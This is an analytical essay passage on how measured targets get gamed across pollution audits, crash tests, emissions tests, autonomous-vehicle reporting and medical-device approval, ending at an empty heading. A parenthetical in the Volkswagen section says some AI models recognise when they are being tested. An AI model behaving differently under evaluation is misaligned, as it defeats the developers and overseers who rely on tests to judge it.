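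Fraser's *Does Automated White-Box Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* describes two controlled experiments that compared people who wrote tests by hand with people who had help from the test generator EvoSuite. The tool increased coverage by up to 300 percent, but people who used it did not find measurably more bugs. Testers can therefore raise a coverage score substantially without finding more bugs. These experiments gave people a new tool rather than a new reward, so they don't show whether a coverage requirement would lead people to neglect other work.

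### Changing who pays the auditor

The Gujarat trial did change the reward, and its subjects were professionals doing their normal work. Since 1996, the state has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plant chose the auditor, negotiated the price and paid the bill, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a full one cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

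Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues designed the alternative with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Out of 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, and the auditors knew that this could happen but not when. In the second year, the auditors also received incentive pay for accuracy.

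Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but independent checks found that 59 percent did. The auditors reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just below the limit, when only 19 percent were. Most of this clustering existed only in the reports, unlike the clustering of refrigerators at the Energy Star requirement. This gaming did not require any plant to neglect another risk.

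The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in rules rather than from better auditors. Reports under the new system still bunched a little below the limit compared with the independent readings.

Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as closure, for readings far above the limit. In January 2015, the regulator made random assignment and double-checking general rules for environmental audits in the state, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

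Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the results do not show how much each part contributed. A regulator that copied only the random assignment might not get the same improvement.

The remedy also differs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken the rewards for measured work when nobody can measure the rest. In Gujarat, the neglected quality was the accuracy of the reports. The regulator could measure it by paying someone to take a second reading, and could then reward it directly.

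Duflo and colleagues suggest that similar reforms would help in other markets where clients choose and pay their auditors. Such reforms would plausibly reduce false reporting in those markets, and they could do the same in outside audits of AI developers. But the trial did not test whether auditors were measuring the right things. Auditors and checkers under both systems measured the same nine pollutants, six in water and three in air. An independent auditor with an incomplete list would still miss whatever was not on it.

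The results for those nine pollutants do give a limited test of crowding out. Water pollution, a top priority for the regulator, fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while air pollution fell by only 0.05. Plants seem to have put most of their effort into the regulator's priorities, but air pollution did not get worse on average. A plant could still have reduced a listed pollutant in a way that released more of an unlisted one. To detect that, the researchers would have had to measure unlisted pollutants at both groups of plants.

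## Car tests: what manufacturers fixed and what they left alone

In 2012, IIHS began rating how well a car protects its driver when the front left corner hits something, and carmakers worked hard to score well. In 2016, the institute moved the barrier to the right and measured what happened to the passenger, which the rating did not cover. The Gujarat trial made no equivalent measurement of unlisted pollutants.

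### A crash test for one side of the car

In the small overlap test, a car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier that covers a quarter of the car's width. The test imitates a crash with a tree, a utility pole or the corner of another car. The barrier misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal impact, so the force goes into the wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet. IIHS added the test because people were still dying in cars rated good in its older moderate overlap test, where the barrier covers 40 percent of the width. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of those cars.

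At first only about 10 percent of the vehicles tested earned a good rating, and 40 percent earned a poor one. By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had made structural changes to 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

Some manufacturers had changed only the side that IIHS tested. Before the 2016 tests, Mays reported in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* that IIHS staff had repeatedly seen cars with extra structures on the driver's side and none on the passenger's side. An IIHS spokesman called this a "Band-Aid approach". A company whose next full redesign was years away could fix the driver's side faster. Mays asked every major carmaker whether it had done this. Honda said it gave both occupants the same level of protection, and Hyundai said it aimed for equivalent performance, though not always with symmetrical parts. Toyota declined to comment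 because the information was proprietary. GM, Nissan and Ford did not respond.

The results that IIHS published in 2016 fit these answers fairly well. All seven SUVs had a good rating on the driver's side.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | Structure on the passenger's side compared with the driver's |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually identical |
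| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked the same, but substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked the same, but substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly different, up to 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly different, up to 13 inches more intrusion |

Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit. The RAV4's door came open, and the Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off. Engineers could see the one-sided reinforcement on those two cars after removing the bumper covers. They could see none on the Forester and the CX-5, and the institute thought the manufacturers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material around the driver only.

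Some of the differences have innocent explanations, though none of these accounts for the 13-inch difference. The steering column and pedals brace the driver's footwell, so the passenger's side will always be a little weaker there. The small gaps in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. The Encore lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags.

A second pair of crash tests greatly strengthens the case that incentives explain the difference. IIHS also ran its older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well enough for a good rating. Carmakers sell many models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run the moderate overlap test on the right-hand side of the car, where their drivers sit. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. The RAV4 therefore protected both front seats in the moderate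 overlap test, which was already run on both sides, but only the driver's seat in the small overlap test, which had been run only on the driver's side.

Haste does not fully explain the pattern either. Mays lists the Encore, the CR-V, the CX-5 and the RAV4 among the cars that manufacturers strengthened without waiting for a redesign, and only two of those four fixes produced a nearly even structure.

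Any carmaker with a crash laboratory could easily have found the weakness by moving the barrier. The hardware shows that carmakers concentrated on the side that was rated. It is less clear that the rating took effort away from passengers. Most cars did badly in the first driver's-side tests, and there is no reason to think the untested passenger's side was any better. Without the rating, both sides would probably have stayed weak for longer. But the institute had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side of many models quickly, and each of those fixes used engineering time that could have gone to the passenger's side of a model already being fixed.

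The passenger's side was no harder to measure than the driver's, so measurement difficulty cannot explain the gap between them. The small overlap test is therefore good evidence about incentives, but weaker evidence about risks that are hard to measure.

### What changed when the passenger's side counted

IIHS said in June 2016 that it might introduce passenger-side ratings, and it released the first official ones in October 2017, covering 13 midsize cars. Ten were rated good and the Volkswagen Jetta acceptable. The Chevrolet Malibu and Volkswagen Passat were rated marginal because the dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the dashboard. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* reports that none of the 13 was rated poor or marginal for structure.

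*IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017), a release reprinted by The Auto Channel, quotes Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the 2016 study, as saying, "Clearly, some manufacturers were paying attention." She pointed to improved passenger airbags that appeared to be designed for the new test and for another that the government was considering. The airbags are better evidence that manufacturers responded than the sound structures are. Sixteen months is a short time to redesign a car body, and nobody had published passenger-side results for these midsize cars before the announcement, so some of them may already have been sound.

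Progress was uneven at first. FenderBender's *Crash tests reveal range of problems for midsize SUVs* reported that when IIHS tested midsize SUVs, nearly all of them 2018 models, it found serious deficiencies in the airbags, belts and structure of some. But by 2023, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

The same thing had happened in the back seat. Carmakers had developed better airbags and seat belts that absorb crash forces to do well in the moderate overlap test, but they put many of them only in the front, according to FenderBender's *Higher Standards Mean Fewer Crash Test Winners*. IIHS updated the test in 2022 to cover rear passengers. No minivan qualified for the awards FenderBender describes, although companies market minivans to families. By the end of 2025, many of the latest award winners had improved their results in the updated test (IIHS, 2025).

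### Whether the one-sided test still saved lives

The evidence supports the claim that the original test saved drivers' lives. In a 2023 study of frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, IIHS compared driver deaths per crash across its driver-side ratings. Compared with drivers of cars rated poor, drivers were 12 percent less likely to die in cars rated good, 11 percent less likely in cars rated acceptable, and 5 percent less likely in cars rated marginal.

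Federal databases do not identify small overlap crashes, so these figures cover all frontal crashes. The benefit in the crashes the test imitates is probably much larger. The researchers adjusted for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics, but cars with good ratings may also have had better brakes or newer airbags. The institute was also evaluating its own programme, although the benefit rose from marginal to acceptable ratings, as it would if the effect were real.

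IIHS's short-term advice to carmakers is also sound. Suppose a company can afford to reinforce two corners this year. It can strengthen the driver's side of two models or both sides of one. If the models sell equally well, the first choice protects more people, because every car on the road has a driver but many have no front passenger.

That argument is weaker when the company redesigns the car from scratch and can strengthen both sides together. It also doesn't help passengers in the cars already sold. More than 1,600 people in the right front seat died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, though no study has shown how many would have survived in cars that protected both sides equally. So the driver-side test was worth having, but a version that sometimes hit the passenger side would probably have been better. IIHS already chose a side at random in its roof-strength tests.

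### Fuel economy in the laboratory and on the road

In Europe's emissions tests, unlike the small overlap test, the score itself became misleading.

The European Union adopted binding limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars in 2009. The official figure came from a laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle, in which the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. CO2 emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel a car burns, so drivers can check the figure against their own fuel records. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, collected those records for years. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Real emissions were about 8 percent above the official figure in cars new in 2001 and 39 percent above it in cars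 new in 2017.

The next table uses drivers' reports to the German website Spritmonitor.de to estimate real emissions for the whole European Union, in grams of CO2 per kilometre.

| Year | Official average | Estimated average on the road | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

People who log their fuel online may not be typical drivers, but that would explain the growing gap only if they became less typical every year. A German survey designed to represent the whole population also gave similar results.

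Between 2008 and 2017, average official emissions fell by 35 grams and average real emissions by 15. The limits still seem to have done some good, since real emissions had fallen by only 4 grams in the previous seven years. But 6 of the 15 grams came in 2009 alone, when the limits were probably too new to explain the whole drop.

Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the growth in the gap to manufacturers optimising for the test and using loopholes. Earlier ICCT studies had ruled out changes in driving style and biofuel use as the main cause. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer released a new generation of a model, when its engineers had a new chance to prepare for the test.

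Much of the gap between fuel use in the test and on the road arose before the car reached the rollers. Laboratories set the rollers to imitate the resistance of air and tyres on a real road, using values that the manufacturer submitted. Independent organisations measured higher resistance for the same kinds of car. One study that Tietge and colleagues cite estimated that these values explained more than a third of the gap, and another estimated that tolerances and flexibilities in laboratory testing explained more than half. The two estimates use different methods and may overlap, so they should not be added together. New equipment explained a smaller part. Air conditioning, for instance, uses fuel on the road but stayed off during the test.

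Neither estimate separates lawful conduct from unlawful. Lawful optimisation could account for a large part of the gap, because a company that uses a tolerance written into the procedure has broken no rule. Such optimisation was still gaming, and it put pressure on competitors, since a manufacturer that reported realistic figures had to spend more to meet the same limit.

The gap stopped growing after 2015. Manufacturers had already met that year's target, so they had little immediate reason to lower their figures further. They may also have used up most of the available flexibility. Tietge and colleagues also mention closer public scrutiny and falling sales of diesel cars, which had larger gaps.

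A more realistic laboratory procedure, the WLTP, began to replace the old one in 2017 and narrowed the gap between official and real emissions, but did not close it. New cars now carry meters that record their fuel use, and *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed data from about 8 million cars. For cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, real emissions were 18 percent above the official figure in 2021 and 19 percent above it in 2023. For plug-in hybrids, which can also charge from the mains, real emissions rose from more than three and a half times the official figure to about five times. The procedure assumes that people drive these cars on electricity much more than they do.

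Excluding zero-emission cars, the official average fell by 16 percent between 2018 and 2023, while the estimated real average fell by 1 percent.

Any manufacturer could have compared official and real fuel consumption, as a Swiss motoring club had done since 1996. The gap in the roller settings shows that some effort went into preparing cars for the test. It is uncertain whether that effort would otherwise have produced more efficient engines, because preparing a car for a test may cost far less than improving it, and the money saved might not have been spent on engineering.

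### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen went further and broke the law. Its diesel scandal concerned nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, rather than CO2. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised the official test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers follows a published pattern of speeds while nobody steers, so software can easily distinguish it from a car on a road. When the readings did not match the test, emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to 10 to 40 times the legal limit.

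Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, in a project that the ICCT commissioned. Europe has since added on-road tests to its own approval procedure. (Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, which creates a similar difficulty for their developers.)

Volkswagen's engineers knew that its cars polluted more on the road than in the test, because they had programmed the cars to do so. There is little sign that work on passing the test crowded out work on reducing road emissions, since the cars already had pollution controls that worked and the company chose to turn them down outside the test. A better list of certified pollutants would not have helped, because it already included nitrogen oxides, the pollutants at issue.

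### Automatic braking for pedestrians

Many new cars have software that looks for pedestrians and brakes if the driver does not. The institute found that these systems cut the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but made almost no difference on dark roads (Carrier Management, 2025).

IIHS at first used daylight tests to rate automatic braking for pedestrians, then added a night test in August 2022. Four of the first 23 vehicles tested at night earned the top rating, while more than half earned the basic rating or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). In night tests by AAA, the American motoring association, cars avoided none of the collisions in 2019 and 60 percent in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

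AAA's 2019 result shows that the weakness in the dark was publicly known three years before IIHS rated it. Cameras also work less well in the dark, and sensors improved over those years, so not all of the progress was due to the rating. But some Ford, Nissan and Toyota models earned the top rating as soon as IIHS began testing at night, so the technology already existed, and other companies had either not bought it or not tuned it.

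In January 2025 IIHS published results for a condition that its ratings did not cover. For *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester at 25 mph as a pedestrian dummy crossed in front of them. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket or reflective strips, and the crossing was unlit, lit to half the level that federal guidance recommends, or lit to the full level.

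In *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, Zino (2025) reports that the CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and the CX-5 in 88 percent. Neither car slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips, which are meant to make people easier to see. More light did not reliably help either, as the CX-5 slowed less for a dummy in white when the crossing was brighter. Claims Journal's *High-Visibility Clothing May Thwart Pedestrian Crash Prevention Sensors* (2025) reported that the Forester stopped in time in every run but one, in which it lost more than 80 percent of its speed.

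Three cars are too few to show how common the problem is. AAA's results with high-visibility clothing were mixed, ranging from better avoidance than usual to a complete failure to detect the pedestrian. It is also unclear why the failure went unmeasured. A carmaker could have tested for it cheaply by changing the dummy's clothes, and road workers wear such clothing every night. But no published memo or earlier accident shows that Honda or Mazda knew about the failure, and nothing shows that their engineers skipped this test to work on a rated one. The Forester shows only that a car could pass. On this evidence, it is just as plausible that the engineers never thought of the test as that rated tests displaced it.

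### Counting the moments when a human takes over

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars, such as Waymo, to report every "disengagement". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined this as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required it. Journalists and investors then compared companies by miles driven per disengagement.

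A company can improve its ratio of miles to disengagements without improving its software. Suppose its cars need a human to take over once every 1,000 miles in a busy city centre and once every 10,000 miles in a quiet suburb. If it drives 10,000 miles in the city, it reports 10 disengagements, or one per 1,000 miles. If it adds 90,000 suburban miles, it reports 19 disengagements in 100,000 miles, or one per 5,263. The score is about five times better even though the cars haven't changed. The company can also improve the score by telling its test drivers to wait a little longer before they take over, which makes the testing more dangerous.

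Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, wrote that companies chose demonstration routes carefully and avoided areas with cyclists and pedestrians to keep disengagements down (quoted in Jalopnik, *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*). Waymo also said publicly that the disengagement metric gave no relevant insight into its system. Both companies had an interest in being judged some other way, but Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen by 134 percent in a year (Claims Journal, 2020), so a bad score doesn't fully explain its criticism.

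Vogt's account is the only direct evidence here that companies directed their effort at improving the metric, and he named no company. A developer would have good reason to start on quiet roads even without the metric. To show that the metric kept cars off difficult streets, a researcher would have to compare where companies tested in California with where they tested in states without such a metric.

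The count was also never a pass mark, and the pressure came from how outsiders used it. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the reports were not designed for comparing companies, and companies did not have to file them for cars with a commercial deployment permit.

California has now abolished the disengagement count. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagements often happened for routine or precautionary reasons and did not offer meaningful insight into safety. The rules adopted in April 2026 instead require monthly reports of system failures when a test driver is in the car, and of vehicles that get stuck when there is no driver. Companies must also report hard braking, collisions and miles driven. They had 120 days from the rules' effective date to set up most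 of the new reporting.

The industry had asked for this change, and the department accepted several of its other requests. For example, the department had planned to make companies describe everything that contributed to each hard-braking event, but dropped the idea because people would have had to review the events by hand. Instead, companies report the time, the place, the speed lost and the type of object that triggered the braking, most of which a computer can record automatically. The department also narrowed the definition of hard braking so that sensible stops would not count against a car. These changes are reasonable responses to the old metric's faults, but they favour whatever is easy to record.

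### Malfunctions and misjudgements

The new count of system failures includes a takeover only if the driver intervened because a malfunction or degradation prevented the system from driving reliably. Car engineers have separate standards for malfunctions and for problems that occur without a malfunction.

ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, covers "functional safety", which means avoiding unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A broken sensor or a software error that disables the brakes falls under this standard. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It applies when every part works as designed but the car is still dangerous, because the design cannot handle something in the car's surroundings or because people misuse the car in a foreseeable way.

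The CR-V's failure to slow for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips probably falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. If the camera, software and brakes all worked as designed, an engineer looking for faults would find none, even though the system did not recognise a person in those clothes.

Engineers can measure the risk of malfunctions much more easily than the risk of misjudgements. They can list a circuit's components, estimate how often each one fails and add up the rates. For the most safety-critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. Nobody can list every situation a car might meet, so engineers following ISO 21448 search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and argue that the ones they have not found are rare enough. Much of this work on misjudgements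 is validation, whereas most work on malfunctions is verification.

The eleven years between the two standards are weak evidence of crowding out. Engineers knew long before 2022 that sensors could misread a scene, but the problem became much more pressing as cars began to rely on cameras and machine learning to decide when to brake or steer, and methods for studying it took time to develop. No published budgets show companies moving people from one problem to the other. Some of the work may help with both problems, since a good simulator can reproduce a broken sensor as well as an unusual pedestrian.

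Before a company can test without a driver in California, it must describe a safety case that covers functional safety and the safety of the intended function, along with AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. The state's routine reports focus more on malfunctions. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car has not slowed for a road worker in reflective strips. The old rules counted this as a disengagement, but under the new ones the company reports it as a system failure only if it treats the missed detection as a malfunction or degradation. The incident would not appear in the hard-braking count, which covers only braking in autonomous mode, or in the collision reports, since there was no collision. The department can demand more information about any incident, but only if it knows the incident happened.

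## Medical devices: what clearance measured and what patients met

Researchers can compare the evidence a regulator accepted with later outcomes more directly for medical devices than for cars. That evidence is often public, and hospitals and cancer registries record what happens to patients afterwards.

### Software that marks mammograms

In June 1998, the FDA approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, a computer-aided detection (CAD) system that highlights suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The radiologist first reads the image alone, then switches on the marks and looks again at each marked spot. According to FDA (1998), the system raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The agency estimated that radiologists overlook about half of the 20 cancers they miss, while the other half look benign. A gain of nearly eight would therefore mean catching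 most of the overlooked cancers.

ImageChecker's manufacturer ran the studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms. Innolitics' device record, *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, shows that the device went through full premarket approval, so the weaknesses of the 510(k) procedure cannot explain what happened next.

Some of the evidence for CAD came from mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal, in women who were later found to have cancer. Researchers checked whether the software marked a lesion in these images. According to Innolitics, a rival to ImageChecker marked lesions worth acting on in 23 percent of them, on average 14 months early. Beudamed's *P970058 S012*, from 2002, records ImageChecker's approved claim as earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of cancers in women with a recent prior mammogram.

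The FDA also knew that CAD had a drawback. One of its medical officers told the advisory panel that ImageChecker could mark 31 to 44 percent more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists were identifying at the time. The panel endorsed the product unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. In a test of the rival product, ten radiologists called back 15.1 percent of women for further examination without the software and 18.1 percent with it.

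Two large studies, published in 2007 and 2015, compared mammography with and without CAD in ordinary practice. Both used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammograms to cancer registries. The 2007 study covered 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of those facilities adopted ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002, and the table compares their results before and after adoption. The 2015 study covered 625,625 digital mammograms of 323,973 women from 2003 to 2009. Its 271 radiologists read about four-fifths of the images with CAD.

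| Measure | 2007 study, before CAD | 2007 study, after CAD | 2015 study, without CAD | 2015 study, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women called back, per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Biopsies, per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 mammograms | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Share of cancers detected | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |

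In the 2007 study, call-backs rose by 3.1 percentage points, almost exactly as much as in the premarket test of the rival product, so premarket testing had predicted this drawback of CAD quite well. The share of cancers detected rose slightly, but only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD, and the true share for CAD could plausibly have been anywhere from 77 to 89 percent. The study therefore could not rule out the improvement that R2 had reported to the FDA.

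The 2015 study included 2,520 cancers among the mammograms read with CAD, and the margin of error for the share detected ran only from 83.6 to 86.9 percent. An improvement of eight points is hard to reconcile with those figures unless radiologists saved the software for difficult images. The researchers adjusted for age and the time since a woman's last mammogram, among other factors. They also looked at 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, and who detected 83.3 percent of cancers with it and 89.6 percent without it. The researchers advised caution about this subgroup result.

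The evidence of harm has weakened since 2007. A follow-up covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, and NEJM Clinician reports that call-backs at the centres that adopted CAD rose only from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, with no change in the share of cancers detected. Yee, in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, described a more favourable study, which found better detection with only a small increase in call-backs. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women, found almost the same number of cancers with one reader using CAD as with two human readers. CAD may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a second reader, but clinics in the United States mostly added it to the work of a single radiologist, and the best evidence shows no benefit from that use.

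### From a mark on the screen to better care

A reader test gives radiologists a set of images, with and without the software, and compares their answers with the known diagnoses. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test with 19 radiologists and 120 cases. With CAD, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1 percent of readings where it was present, up from 32.2 percent. They also called back 23.9 percent of healthy cases, up from 16.9 percent.

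In that test, 31 of the 120 cases were cancers, compared with about five in a thousand in ordinary screening. The software left an average of 2.8 marks per case, so a radiologist reading 1,000 screening mammograms would have to review about 2,800 marks. Even if CAD helped radiologists find a fifth more cancers, as its most optimistic supporters believed, it would help catch only about one otherwise missed cancer in those 1,000 mammograms. A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of false marks in a row may well dismiss the useful one too.

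The software can also mislead radiologists by leaving a lesion unmarked. In another reader test, radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible lesions abnormal when CAD had not marked them. A test that runs the software alone on old images can't detect this effect, because no radiologist reads them.

Finding more cancers may not improve anyone's health. CAD is good at spotting specks of calcium, which often accompany ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct. In the 2015 study, radiologists using CAD found more of this condition (1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms, against 0.9 without it) but no more invasive cancers. Some cases of ductal carcinoma in situ would never have become dangerous, and treating those exposes women to surgery or radiation for no benefit, yet each one counts as a success in a detection score.

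The current federal rule for this kind of software still focuses on readers' performance. As reproduced by Innolitics, it requires a manufacturer to show that the device improves that performance, using measures of diagnostic accuracy and enough cases from important subgroups of patients. The rule does not mention survival or any other patient outcome.

Approval probably did not crowd out better studies of CAD, at least before 1998. The 2007 study estimated that measuring the effect on detection reliably would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software. No company could have collected that many for a product it was not yet allowed to sell.

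That excuse weakened as the software spread. In 2001, three years after approval, radiologists were using CAD for less than 5 percent of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The data for a large study now existed, but neither approval nor payment required anyone to analyse them. When researchers eventually did so, with public money, CAD was costing more than $400 million a year. The timing suggests that payment did more than approval to spread CAD, although approval made payment possible.

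### Pulse oximeters and the pooled error

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger and estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, which can make the reading too high in people with darker skin. A doctor who trusts the reading may withhold oxygen from a patient who needs it.

In 2013 guidance, the FDA recommended testing each oximeter on at least ten healthy volunteers, taking at least 200 readings and comparing them with arterial blood samples. At least two volunteers, or 15 percent of the group if that was more, should have dark skin. The certified metric was the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, calculated across all volunteers' readings together. For an ordinary finger clip, it had to be no more than 3 percentage points.

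Suppose ten volunteers give 20 readings each. The error is always 2 points for the eight with lighter skin, while the device always reads 5 points too high for the two with darker skin. The average squared error is 8.2, so the pooled error is 2.9 and the device passes. But a patient with darker skin whose true oxygen saturation is 87 percent, which is dangerously low, would get a reassuring reading of 92. With five volunteers from each group, the pooled error would be 3.8 and the same device would fail.

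Squaring the errors also hides their direction. A reading 5 points too low adds as much to the score as one 5 points too high, although a reading that is too high is usually more dangerous.

Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests in American hospital patients. They counted how often the blood test showed an oxygen saturation below 88 percent when the oximeter read between 92 and 96 percent, a range most doctors would find acceptable. At the University of Michigan, this happened in 11.7 percent of measurements from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from white patients. The study used patients' recorded race rather than measuring their skin colour, and very sick patients differ from healthy volunteers in other ways, so the gap may not be due to pigment alone.

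Manufacturers could have known much earlier that pulse oximeters performed poorly in people with darker skin. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises an article by Lipnick and colleagues, who note that the first reports of this problem appeared nearly 40 years ago. Measuring it was not difficult, because a company already had volunteers, blood samples and a laboratory. It needed only to recruit more people with darker skin and report their results separately.

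Weak incentives are a more plausible explanation. A study in JAMA searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Before the 2013 guidance, 4.1 percent of the summaries contained at least one of these terms, compared with 25 percent since 2016, according to the trade magazine Sleep Review. A company may have tested a diverse group without mentioning it in the summary, so the figures do not measure testing directly. Still, the increase suggests that manufacturers pay some attention to a request they are free to ignore, though the low total shows that this attention is limited.

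No published budget or memo shows whether the pooled metric drew effort away from patients with darker skin or just failed to attract any. It could have caused direct harm if a company used the same calibration for every patient and adjusted it to minimise the pooled error. The calibration would then mostly fit the majority of the company's volunteers, building a trade-off between groups into the device. But no public record shows that manufacturers did this, and readings were already inaccurate in darker skin long before the 2013 guidance.

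In January 2025, the FDA proposed a better test in a draft titled *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which mainly concerns oximeters for hospitals and doctors' offices (Al-Faruque, 2025). The draft recommends testing more participants and recording their skin tone both by comparison with a colour chart and by calculation from an instrument's reading. Manufacturers of new devices that perform comparably across skin tones could state this prominently on the label. Manufacturers of existing oximeters could submit data to qualify for the same statement, and the agency planned to review the data within 30 days and publish a list of qualifying products (Undark, 2025). The label and the list would give hospitals a reason to prefer the better devices.

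These are still recommendations. The 2025 document is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", and even a final version would not be binding. Comments closed in March 2025, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists a pulse oximeter guidance, under a new title, among those the agency intends to work on. The draft also excludes oximeters sold for sport or general wellness, which the FDA does not review, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*.

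### What the files on AI devices contain

The CAD and oximeter cases are well known partly because something went wrong. Surveys of every AI device the FDA has authorised are less selective. An early one, *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021), covered 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the public summaries described only retrospective studies, which test software on data hospitals have already collected.

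More recent surveys give very different figures depending on what they count as evidence. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for any clinical performance study in the public documents of 903 devices authorised by August 2024. They found one for 505 devices, or 56 percent. Another 218 had no such study, and the documents for the remaining 180 gave too little information to tell.

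In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) set a much higher standard. They searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register, and found trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025. The primary endpoint, the result a trial is mainly designed to measure, was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 trials and something like workflow in three. In only three trials was it an outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness, quality of life or readmission to hospital.

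The title's "3 actually tested" is somewhat too strong. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's own summaries, so they would have missed unlinked trials, unregistered studies and companies' private studies. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so their figures don't show that AI devices are worse than others. Some devices may not need an outcome trial. An accuracy test may be enough for software that only measures an organ's size faster than a technician can. Even so, the true share would have to be at least ten times the reported one for outcome evidence to look common.

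### What recalls can and cannot show

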